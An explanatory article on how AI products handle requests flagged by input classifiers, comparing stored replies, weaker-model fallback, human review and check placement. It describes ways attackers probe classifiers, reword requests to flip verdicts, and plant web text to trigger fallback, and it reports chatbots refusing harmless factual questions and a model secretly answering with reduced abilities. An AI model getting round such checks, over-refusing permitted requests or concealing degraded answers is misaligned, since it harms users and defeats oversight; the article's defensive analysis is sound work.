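# Fixed responses for flagged AI requests: design, false positives and attack surface

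## What happens to a flagged request

Many AI products run each request through an input classifier before it reaches the language model. The classifier is a program, usually a trained model itself, that reads the request and scores it for policy violations. If the score is high enough, the classifier flags the request, which means the system must not handle it in the normal way. One option is to skip the language model and send a fixed response, which a person wrote beforehand, such as a polite sentence or a bare error code. The route from the flag to that response is the fixed-response path.

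Software companies now offer fixed responses as a ready-made setting. In Agent Studio, the search company Algolia's tool for building chat assistants, customers describe the kinds of message they want to block and write a reply for each. A separate language model compares every incoming message with those descriptions. If one matches, the assistant returns the prepared reply without calling the model that would otherwise have answered. Algolia's suggested categories for an online shop include off-topic questions and mentions of competitors, so a "harmful" request is often just one that the operator's policy forbids.

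### Two requests to a shop assistant

Take a customer-support assistant for an electronics shop. Suppose its classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the operator has set the threshold, the score at or above which the classifier flags a request, to 0.80. (The messages and scores here are hypothetical.)

A customer asks whether she can replace her laptop's battery herself. The classifier returns a score of 0.03. This is below the threshold, so the system passes her message to the main model, which writes an answer about her laptop. Apart from a slight delay, she sees no sign of the check.

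Another customer asks the assistant to make a receipt for a phone he never bought so that he can claim a cash refund. The message scores 0.94, so the system flags it and doesn't pass it to the main model. The customer sees a reply that the shop wrote in advance. Algolia's sample wording is "I can only help with questions about our products and services." If the shop hasn't written a reply, the customer sees the default, "I cannot process this request."

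Real products differ from this sketch in a few ways. Algolia calls its prepared text a "fallback response", which is easy to confuse with model fallback, where the system sends a flagged request to another, usually less capable, model. When Algolia's assistants stream their answers word by word, the check runs while the main model is already writing. A language model that sorts messages into categories can return just the category, with no visible number to compare with a threshold.

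*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that returns scores. The surrounding application sets the threshold and determines what happens next, so a flag doesn't require a fixed response. The application might block the message, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, or pass it to a person for review. A consumer chatbot and a research tool can therefore use the same classifier and treat the same message differently.

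### The four outcomes

Both requests above got the result the shop would want. Two kinds of request and two branches give four possible results, two of which are mistakes.

| | Flagged: the user gets a fixed response | Not flagged: the main model gets the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct flag. The request for a forged receipt scores 0.94. | Miss, or false negative. A request for the same forgery, worded as help with a document, scores 0.35. |
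| **Harmless request** | False positive. A customer reports that somebody used a fake receipt in her name, and her message scores 0.86. | Correct pass. The battery question scores 0.03. |

The fraud victim's message shares most of its vocabulary with the fraudster's. The classifier's decision boundary, which divides the inputs it flags from those it passes, has to separate the two messages, but in this example it is in the wrong place.

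After a miss, the main model can still decline the request, and some systems also check its answer (Algolia's can). A false positive can't be corrected within that turn, because the fixed response bypasses the main model, the component most able to work out what the customer meant.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags. People easily confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which can differ widely from it. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of the harmful ones and 99 of the harmless ones. The false positive rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%, but 99 of the 189 fixed responses the system sent, more than half, answered harmless requests.

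### A fixed reply is not a fixed decision

The reply to a flagged request is deterministic. It is the same stored text every time, and a lawyer can approve it in advance. But the decision to send it usually comes from a trained classifier, which can be wrong. Even when a classifier always gives identical text the same score, as some do, nobody can tell beforehand which messages will score above 0.80, and a small change of wording may move a message across that threshold.

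LangChain, which makes a software framework for building AI agents, uses "deterministic" more narrowly. Its documentation applies the term to checks based on rules, such as keyword lists and text patterns, and calls checks that use classifiers or language models "model-based". Under that usage, a classifier that triggers a fixed reply is a model-based check, even though the reply is deterministic.

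With a keyword rule the decision is fixed too. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* (2026), a programming recipe for content moderation, combines a language model's decision with fixed rules. The model first labels text as safe, for review, or to block. Hard rules then check for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses, and any match changes the label to block, regardless of the model's label. In the recipe's example, the model labels a friendly product comment safe, but the rule blocks it because it contains an email address, as anyone who had read the rule could have predicted.

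A predictable rule can still be wrong. Shop customers often give their email addresses so that staff can find an order, and on a help desk Temporal's rule would block every one of those messages. But the operator could easily find and explain the error. A classifier might handle the email address correctly but wrongly flag the fraud victim, and nobody could trace that mistake to a line of code.

At the other end, a model declines in its own words, and both the decision and the reply vary. This makes refusals hard to count. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of models that turn away legitimate cybersecurity work, searched responses for typical phrases: statements of inability, appeals to policy, ethical disclaimers and warnings about misuse. Three of its researchers then labelled 200 responses by hand. The phrase search agreed with the majority label 80% of the time and found more refusals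 than the researchers did. Fixed responses are easier to count because the system can log each one as it goes out, but the log counts every flag without separating correct ones from false positives.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for vetting changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure, acknowledges a split much like the one in the fixed-response path. Its gate enforces the protocol strictly, but the judgement behind the gate remains "probabilistic and calibration-dependent".

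### Older ideas behind the design

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for mechanisms that guard stored data. One is fail-safe defaults, which they trace to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default, and the designer lists the conditions that permit it. They argue that a mistake in such a mechanism tends to keep out someone who should have been let in, which people notice quickly. If the designer instead lists the conditions for refusal, a mistake tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A classifier that searches for harmful requests works this second way, so the requests it misses may also go unnoticed. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) is closer to the 1975 advice because its input check rejects any request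 outside the agent's intended job.

The same principle applies when the classifier breaks down. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding assistants, fails closed, meaning that it blocks a request if a timeout (ten seconds by default), a network error or an unreadable answer leaves it without a verdict. It does so because a miss exposes data irreversibly, whereas a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". Algolia's filter fails open: if the classifier is unavailable, messages go through, and in production they do so silently. That seems an acceptable way to keep the assistant running when the filter only screens for competitor mentions, but in a filter against serious harm it is the unnoticed failure that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. Failing closed does not make PolicyGuard a filter that permits only what it recognises as safe, however.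 When its classifier is working, it still lets through whatever it fails to recognise as confidential. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

A second line of work concerns when a classifier should decline to classify. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject doubtful inputs. Let *w* be the probability of the input's likeliest class. If the system answers, it errs with probability 1 − *w*. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *d* for a rejection, the system should reject whenever 1 − *w* is greater than *d*. For example, if the penalty for an error is ten times that for a rejection, *d* is 0.1, and the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. The system will also reject some inputs that it would have classified correctly, and more of them as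 the rule gets stricter.

Chow's rule is useful for thinking about costs, but a flag is not quite a rejection in Chow's sense. A rejected input is one the classifier cannot place, and it typically goes to a person or a slower procedure that can. The shop's filter has no such middle category. It passes a message that scores 0.50, the most doubtful score possible, while the fraud victim at 0.86 gets a fixed reply and no further review. Persona Guardrail considers a design with a real reject option, in which a fast lookup handles the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. This hybrid classified more accurately, but Persona Guardrail uses a single language-model classifier because the hybrid meant maintaining two systems.

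The earlier design most similar in structure is the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2001) proposed in *Using simplicity to control complexity* for systems that contain software too complex to verify. Sha's later paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains the idea with a system that has two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can prove correct and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program first but allows it only to rearrange the items. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the fast program runs late or gets the order wrong, the system runs Bubble Sort instead. The output is always correct and usually quick. For machines that move, it is often impossible to tell whether a command is correct, so the system checks whether the machine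 would stay within its stability limits after carrying it out. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which flies under a sophisticated new controller but is meant to stay within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

An input classifier that switches from a complex model to a simple stored reply works much like this, but the most important difference is that the stored reply does not complete the user's task. Bubble Sort still sorts the list when it takes over, and the older control laws still fly the aeroplane, but a fraud victim who receives a fixed response is no better off than before she wrote. Some newer AI systems do keep a fallback that can do the task, as in Sha's design. In *GURU* (2026), a system of AI agents for engineering work, the fallback for the learned agents is a validated solver or a similar algorithm, which can still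 produce an answer.

The switch is also weaker, because no test can establish that a sentence is harmless in the way a program can establish that a list is in order. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging language models' advice on industrial equipment, borrows the separation between an untrusted model and an independent check but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees. The timing also differs. Sha's check examines what the complex component has produced or is about to do. An input classifier examines only the user's request, so it will sometimes stop a request that the main model would have answered harmlessly or declined by itself.

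The analogy does hold in one respect, because the stored reply is simple enough to trust completely. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should stop. It can't change the stored reply, because no model generates that reply. But the classifier that triggers the reply still takes the attacker's text as input.

### What a builder needs to find out

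Whether the path is worth having depends on what harmless users lose, what attackers learn, and how much exposure remains. A harmless user flagged by mistake gets a reply that does nothing for their problem. Because the reply is identical every time, attackers can tell when they have hit the filter. They can use that for probing, which means sending many requests to find the classifier's decision boundary. A system's attack surface is the set of all points at which an attacker's input can influence it. Keeping flagged requests away from the main model removes some of that influence, but the classifier is itself a new point of contact, and every harmful request it misses still reaches the model.

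## Choosing between a fixed reply, a weaker model and a person

The electronics shop answered every flagged message with the same stored sentence, so the fraud victim whose message scored 0.86 got the same reply as the forger. The shop could instead have sent her message to a less capable model, sent it to the main model with an instruction to decline, or passed it to a member of staff.

| Treatment | What the user gets | What an attacker can still influence | Cost and delay | If the flag was wrong |
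|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | The stored text | Only the classifier's decision | The check alone | No help; the user must reword or give up |
| Less capable model | An answer, often a good one | Whatever the weaker model writes | The check plus a second model's answer | Usually a somewhat worse answer |
| Same model, told to decline | A refusal that fits the question | Whatever the main model writes, including whether it obeys | The check plus a full-price answer | The model may notice and help in part |
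| A person | A considered decision | The reviewer's judgement and the length of the queue | Staff time, and a wait | The reviewer can put it right, late |

With a fixed response, the operator pays only for the check. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how long different judges take to screen a message. Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities and writes no text, took 0.7 seconds, while five general-purpose language models took between 4 and 24. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The AI company Anthropic charges $8, about 190 times as much, for the same amount of input to its strongest public model, according to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. However, Jev flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9–17% for the language models. These requests resembled harmful ones,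 so the rate should be lower for a shop's ordinary traffic.

Telling the main model to decline gives the most natural refusal. The model can explain what it won't do, and it may recognise that the fraud victim is reporting a forgery and direct her to the right department. But this exposes the model to the attacker's text, which the check was meant to prevent, and leaves only an instruction and the model's training to stop it from complying. Language models can be easy to sway with such text. When Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to judge requests, adding one sentence that changed a request's apparent purpose reversed 56% of its blocks, compared with 9% of Jev's. They caution that some of the altered requests may have deserved to pass. Judging requests is also a different task from declining them when instructed, so the figure is only a rough guide.

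A person can do things that no model in the path can, such as phoning the customer, but reviewing every flag takes many people. In the earlier example, 10,000 requests produced 189 flags. If a reviewer spends four minutes on each (a guess), they take 12.6 hours. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would need nearly 160 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Attackers can add to the load. Li and colleagues describe, but only briefly probe, an attack that pushes ordinary traffic into review, filling the queue with harmless cases and leaving reviewers less attention for the rest.

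### How Claude Fable 5 hands requests to weaker models

Anthropic relied mainly on a weaker model. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that stop the model from answering the requests they flag. The launch announcement listed three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's capabilities to train a competing one. In all three, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answered flagged requests instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". In a fourth area, the development of rival AI models, Fable 5 itself answered with secretly reduced abilities, but Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about a day, as Fortune (2026) reported.

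The routing has changed since the launch. The table combines information from the Fable 5.2 product page and two Anthropic guides, one for app users (*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*) and one for developers (*Refusals and fallback*).

| What the classifier looks for | Who answered at launch | Who answers in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
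| Biology and chemistry with both good and harmful uses, such as virology | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Opus 4.8, as part of distillation | No recommended fallback |
| A narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models | Fable 5, with reduced abilities | An Opus model |

The case for a weaker model is that it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which is true of Opus 4.8 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Opus 4.8 was also already on public sale, so an attacker switched to it gains little new. Test results fit this account. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such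 as exploit development, while Fable 5 with its fallback on performed about as well as Opus 4.8. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests outright, it made no progress on the cyberattack tasks. Fallback therefore gives an attacker Opus 4.8's level of help, which a fixed response would have denied him. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in the outright-blocking tests, so the results show what happens after a request is flagged but give little evidence of how often the safeguards miss harmful requests.

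The same reasoning probably explains why the two main categories, biology and cybersecurity, go to different models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks in biology, so Opus 5 answers biology questions under safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. In offensive cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own check that passes requests down to Opus 4.8, so sending Fable 5's flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 would often add a step. In each field, Anthropic seems to pick the newest model whose abilities in that field it considers safe enough.

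Sending a request to a weaker model helps only when the harm depends on the stronger model's extra ability. The shop's forger wants a plausible receipt, which a weaker model could probably produce about as well as the best one. If the shop sent his request to a cheaper model, it would save money without preventing the fraud. The capability a model adds also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have helped attackers a great deal. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero for added capability.

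### How often the fallback runs, and what it saves

Anthropic expects many of Fable 5's flags to be wrong. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. The classifiers should stop the first two groups. They also stop a large fraction of the third and some of the fourth, because Anthropic set a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models to let fewer dangerous requests through.

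At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The share of requests that triggered one could be much smaller, because a session can hold many requests. If every session had 20 requests and 5% of sessions had a single fallback, only one request in 400 would have triggered it. The figure isn't a false positive rate, since Anthropic didn't separate correct flags from wrong ones. It also averages over all users, and fallbacks can be more common for people who work in the checked areas. Anthropic warns in its guide that even routine cybersecurity tasks can bring high fallback rates, and it advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. The figure also predates later changes, including a narrower biology check in August and a cyber check for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that this cyber check steps in about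 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Benchmark results give a rough idea of how much a fallback model helps. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, and still scored 53%, a record at the time. It came first on an index that combines several tests when Opus 4.8 answered the prompts it refused, but it ranked much lower where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. A fixed response to a harmless chemistry question scores zero, while an answer from Opus 4.8 has a fair chance of being correct.

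Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic extended the check to most of biology and chemistry and added the fallback. A few wrong refusals in a small field may be tolerable, but fixed refusals across all of biology would have made the model useless to students and doctors. Anthropic says starting with a very broad classifier let it release the model while it worked on a more precise one.

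### When the refusal stands

Some flagged users get no answer from any model. A prompt that asks Claude to write out its internal reasoning has no recommended fallback, and Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also block such requests outright. Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead, because Claude will still give a short explanation of its answer or list the evidence for it. An honest user therefore loses little, while someone trying to copy the model's reasoning to train another model gets no answer, even from a weaker one.

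A refusal also stands if every model in a developer's list declines, or if the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit (the cap on how many requests it accepts). Anthropic warns developers to set that limit with the expected number of refusals in mind. If they don't, an abusive user who triggers many flags could use up the fallback model's capacity, and honest users of the same application would then get refusals when their requests are wrongly flagged.

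The default differs by product. Anthropic's own apps switch flagged requests to a weaker model unless the user turns switching off. With switching off, a flag pauses the conversation so that the user can edit the message or choose a weaker model. Developers who reach Fable 5 through the API, the interface that other programs use, get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. The same question to the same model can therefore be handled differently in two apps because one developer did not set up a fallback.

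Fallback is also slower and more expensive than a stored reply. The user waits for the refused attempt before the second model starts, and the second model's answer is billed. If the flag concerned biology, frontier AI development or internal reasoning, Anthropic charges for the refused attempt too, even when it produced no text. The charge is meant to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and Anthropic says it sees few false positives in these categories. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a flagged biology question with a 100,000-token document attached would cost a dollar before any model had answered, while a flagged cybersecurity question would cost nothing at that stage.

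Falling back to a weaker model creates two security risks. Fable's checks cover files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's words, so someone who plants text on a web page might be able to switch another person's assistant to the weaker model. That model, Opus 4.8, then reads the whole flagged request, including any jailbreak in it, and has to rely on its own safeguards. A fixed reply avoids both risks, although planted text could still trigger it.

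For some requests, no model can tell whether the flag was right, because a penetration tester and a burglar may type the same words. As Anthropic puts it, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization, and a classifier that sees only the conversation often can't determine either. Anthropic lets security teams and life-science organisations apply for verified access with looser checks. This requires one decision per organisation, whereas a human review queue would require one per message.

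### Google's election replies

In 2024, Google took a much blunter approach by restricting which election-related queries its Gemini chatbot would answer. TechRadar's *Google restricts Gemini AI in answering election-based questions* quotes the company's announcement that it did so "out of an abundance of caution". Field reported in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* that the restriction began in the United States and India. Users got what looked like stored text: "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now."

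The filter also blocked questions that weren't about voting. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* reports that Gemini gave that reply to a question about the shooting, a major news event. Google could argue that a false statement about a breaking political story does more damage than no answer, but Gemini also refused to answer people who were asking about plain facts.

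By autumn 2026, Gemini was answering election questions. Google's post *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes tools in Gemini and Google Search that connect users with polling locations, registration deadlines and live results, but gives no end date for the 2024 restriction. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reports that on October 28, Gemini named Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 presidential election and gave the vote totals. AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, responded to the same question by referring users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission.

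AI Mode's refusal depended on where the user seemed to be. Molloy (2026) writes in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that reporters who connected through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada got straight answers. A journalist in Britain got Biden's name until she switched her connection to the United States. Google called the refusals a technical gap, which Molloy notes nobody outside the company can check. It's also unclear whether the refusal was stored text or written by a model under instructions, since the two can look the same to a user.

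*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four leading chatbots. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on another study, which found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline may lose her vote. A stored link to the official site avoids that error as long as someone keeps the link current.

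Other companies decided to answer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) argues that models can help the democratic process if they answer accurately and impartially, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* lists reliable information about voting and results among its aims. For a question such as where to vote, the two approaches give nearly the same result, because the best answer is often a link to an official lookup page. They differ on who won the 2020 election, because the answer is one word and a referral to the National Archives makes the user search for it. Google's 2024 reply did worst because it had to cover every question about elections and politicians, and no single text could answer more than a few of them.

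### Users who mention suicide

Crisis referrals are the strongest case for stored text. A hotline number has to be exactly right, and the person reading it may be unable to check it. A stored referral also stays the same until somebody edits it, while a model's replies can get worse from one version to the next. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the model responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, although it generally performed similarly to earlier models on policy-related prompts.

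California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, makes crisis referrals compulsory for companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. As enacted, the law forbids operators from offering such a chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services, such as a hotline or text line, and operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites. Chatbots used only for customer service fall outside the definition, so the electronics shop would have no duty under this law.

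SB 243 requires that the chatbot not produce the harmful content and that the operator refer the user to a crisis service. It doesn't prescribe any wording, so the referral can be a fixed notice or one that a model writes. The law also doesn't require the system to bypass the main model, so the notice could appear above an ordinary reply. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued.

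It is harder to decide whether the notice should replace the model's reply. If it does, the model can't produce anything harmful in that turn, but a user who has just described a crisis gets only a phone number and may feel rejected. If the notice accompanies a reply, a false positive does little damage. For example, a novelist who asks about a character's suicide sees a hotline number she doesn't need and then gets her answer. But the main model still answers the message, so the operator has to trust it with the conversations where a bad reply could do the most harm. A third option, for a service with staff, is to show the notice at once and alert a trained person.

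### A rule with four actions

An operator can treat different flags differently. TypeSafe publishes a rule for Jev that chooses among four actions, and Li and colleagues used that rule in their tests. Jev gives a probability for each of four yes-or-no questions about a message: whether it is a jailbreak attempt, a harmful request, a request for medical advice or a sign of self-harm. It also scores the message's severity.

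If any of the four probabilities reaches 0.35, the message goes to review. At 0.70 the system blocks it, except that a high self-harm score sends it to a support path. A severity score of 2 or more turns a review into a block. Messages that reach neither threshold pass to the main model. Applied to the hypothetical shop messages, with invented severity scores and one new message, the rule works like this:

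| Message | Highest probability | Severity | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I replace my laptop's battery? | 0.03 | 0 | Pass |
| A forged receipt, worded as help with a document | 0.35 | 1 | Review |
| The same message, if Jev judged it more severe | 0.35 | 2 | Block |
| A customer reports a fake receipt in her name | 0.86 | 1 | Block |
| An open request for a forged receipt | 0.94 | 2 | Block |
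| A customer writes that he wants to end his life | 0.91 (self-harm) | 3 | Support |

The forger who disguised his request got past the shop's single threshold of 0.80, but here a person reviews it. Chow described this reject option, which the shop's filter lacked. It doesn't help the fraud victim, because her mistaken score is too high to fall in the middle band. To help her, the shop would also have to send some high scores to a person, perhaps everything between 0.70 and 0.90, and pay for the extra reviews.

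As Li and colleagues state the rule, it could also lead to a refusal for a person who hints at suicide, while someone who speaks of it openly gets support. For example, a message that scores 0.50 for self-harm, with a severity of 2, would first go to review, and its severity would then turn the review into a block. An operator who copies the rule should add an exception so that self-harm scores never lead to a block.

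Low confidence can be another reason to send a request to a person. In one of Li and colleagues' attacks, 19 of the 79 requests that Jev had flagged moved to a milder action, including seven that moved to "pass". Jev's confidence was low in all seven, so a rule that sends low-confidence verdicts to a person would have caught them. Seven cases are few, but the rule is easy to write, and the number of extra reviews it creates depends on how often Jev is unsure about ordinary messages.

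### Matching the treatment to the request

The choice depends mostly on whether one reply could be right for nearly everyone who triggers the flag, including people flagged by mistake. It also depends on whether a weaker model could do the same harm, and on how harmful a miss would be. When a miss would be more harmful, operators tend to lower the threshold, which flags more harmless users. The table gives a starting point for each combination.

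| How narrow is the right answer? | How harmful is a miss? | How common are false positives? | Treatment to try first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text suits nearly everyone | Mild | Rare or common | Fixed response | Asking a shop assistant where to vote |
| One part suits everyone, the rest varies | Severe | Common | Fixed notice together with a model's reply or a person | A user who mentions suicide |
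| Answers vary widely | Severe, but only with a strong model's help | Common | Less capable model | University-level virology |
| Answers vary widely | Severe, even with a weak model's help | Rare | Fixed response | A narrow list of bioweapons questions |
| Answers vary widely | Severe, and the words don't reveal who is asking | Common | A person, or verified access in advance | Penetration testing |
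| Answers vary widely | Mild | Common | Same model, told what to decline | Comparing the shop's prices with a competitor's |

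## Placing the check so that the model does not run

With a fixed response, an attacker can influence only the classifier's decision, provided that the main model doesn't start processing the request before it is flagged. In several widely used products, the model may start before then. The user gets the same fixed response either way, so nobody can tell from the reply whether the model ran.

In the basic arrangement described in Algolia's documentation, a flagged message gets the prepared reply "without calling the LLM". With streaming, the input check runs alongside the main model. If the check finds a violation partway through, Algolia signals the client (the shop's web page or app) to discard the text it has already received and display the prepared reply.

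So if the electronics shop streams its replies, the forger's request reaches the main model, and the first lines of a fake receipt may appear on his screen before the shop's chat page deletes them. A page built with the Vercel AI SDK, a library for chat interfaces, deletes them automatically, but a shop with its own interface must add code to handle the signal, or the text will stay on the screen.

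### Four orders of events

How far the main model has got by the time of the flag depends on where the check sits.

| Arrangement | Has the model read the input? | Has it written anything? | Could it have called a tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking check | No | No | No |
| Concurrent check | Yes, at least in part | Yes, if the check is slower than the model | Yes, if the check is slower than the model |
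| Check on the streamed answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probe on the model's activations | Yes | Usually | Yes, unless the system holds tool calls back |

A blocking check is the only one of the four that keeps the main model from running on a flagged message. The system sends each message to the classifier, waits for the verdict, and calls the main model only if the message passes.

With a concurrent check, the system sends the message to the classifier and the main model at the same time. *Speculative Generation*, a manual page for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software, describes the result as a race. If the classifier finishes first, the system cancels the model's work if the message is flagged and waits for the model's answer if it passes. If the model finishes first, the system holds the answer until the classifier finishes and discards it if the message is flagged. The model may therefore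 write a complete answer to a flagged message, but users never see any of it. This is stricter than Algolia's practice of showing the text and then withdrawing it.

A check on the streamed answer starts later still, when the model has read the whole request and is writing. These checks differ in how much text users can see before it is scanned. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for renting out models. In the default mode, Bedrock holds back each piece of the answer until it has scanned it. In the other, it sends pieces immediately and scans them in the background, so a user may see some forbidden text before Bedrock blocks the rest. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default scanning interval of 50 characters, or about nine words. Algolia's output check waits until the whole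 answer has streamed, so a fast reader may finish the answer before the check starts.

Claude's replies to flagged requests break off partway. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows a response with only the text "Hello.." and the stop reason "refusal". Developers pay for the output generated before the break, according to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*.

As a language model processes each token, its layers compute lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. Its score at token *t* is σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*), where ψₜ holds the activations, *W* holds the weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

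Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built around such a probe to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model generates its answer. It averages over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't set it off.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange.
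3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses if the result is high enough.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the probe passed on.

A probe can't work without running the model, because it reads the model's activations, which don't exist until the model processes the input. At the earliest, it could flag a message after the model has processed all of it but before the model writes anything. A probe takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a small separate model takes about 8 billion. Most traffic is harmless and would go to the main model anyway,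 so the probe adds almost no compute. However, only a company that runs the model itself can read its activations, so a business that uses a model through an API can't add a probe.

### Default settings

NeMo Guardrails uses a blocking check by default. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the input checks inspect the message before the software calls the application's language model. The race described above is an experimental option that works only for answers sent whole. With streaming, NeMo returns to the blocking order, whereas streaming makes the check concurrent in Algolia's product. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, NeMo also turns the race off if an input check rewrites messages, for example to mask card numbers, because the model would otherwise read the unmasked text.

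In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input checks start alongside the model and its tools unless the developer sets `runInParallel` to false, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. OpenAI warns that under the default, the model may already have used tokens or run tools when the check triggers.

OpenAI also publishes a separate library, likewise called Guardrails, in which the developer chooses when each check runs. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes a "preflight" stage that runs before the model and an "input" stage that runs in parallel with it. Its examples put moderation and personal data masking in the preflight stage but jailbreak detection in the input stage. A developer who copies that layout lets the main model process the messages most likely to manipulate it.

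It is less clear whether Bedrock, by default, runs the model on an input it blocks. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service evaluates the input first. If it blocks the input, it returns the configured message, and the model's inference is "discarded". That could mean that the model never starts, or that it starts and Bedrock throws the work away. AWS doesn't charge for the model in this case, but that doesn't show whether the model ran. The same page mentions parallel evaluation, but this means that a guardrail's policies are evaluated in parallel with one another, not with the model.

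### What running in parallel saves

Suppose the check takes 200 milliseconds (ms) and the main model takes 800 ms to produce its first word. A customer with a harmless question waits 1,000 ms if the model starts after the check finishes, but only 800 ms if they run in parallel, because the check finishes while the model is still preparing its answer. In general, the parallel wait is the longer of the two times rather than their sum, so running in parallel saves the shorter time.

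If the check flags a customer's message, the customer gets the stored reply after 200 ms in both arrangements. In the parallel arrangement, the system cancels the model 600 ms before its first word would have appeared.

The results change with slower checks. The table keeps the model at 800 ms and adds three measured check times. Red Hat, a software company that helps develop NeMo Guardrails, timed a small classifier at about 90 ms per message on a laptop. The other two times, from Li and colleagues, are for Jev and for the fastest general-purpose language model in their test.

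| Check | First word, in sequence | First word, in parallel, if the system waits for the verdict | First word, in parallel, if it doesn't wait | Text on screen before a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, 90 ms | 890 ms | 800 ms | 800 ms | None |
| The example, 200 ms | 1,000 ms | 800 ms | 800 ms | None |
| Jev, 700 ms | 1,500 ms | 800 ms | 800 ms | None |
| Language model, 4,000 ms | 4,800 ms | 4,000 ms | 800 ms | 3.2 seconds' worth |

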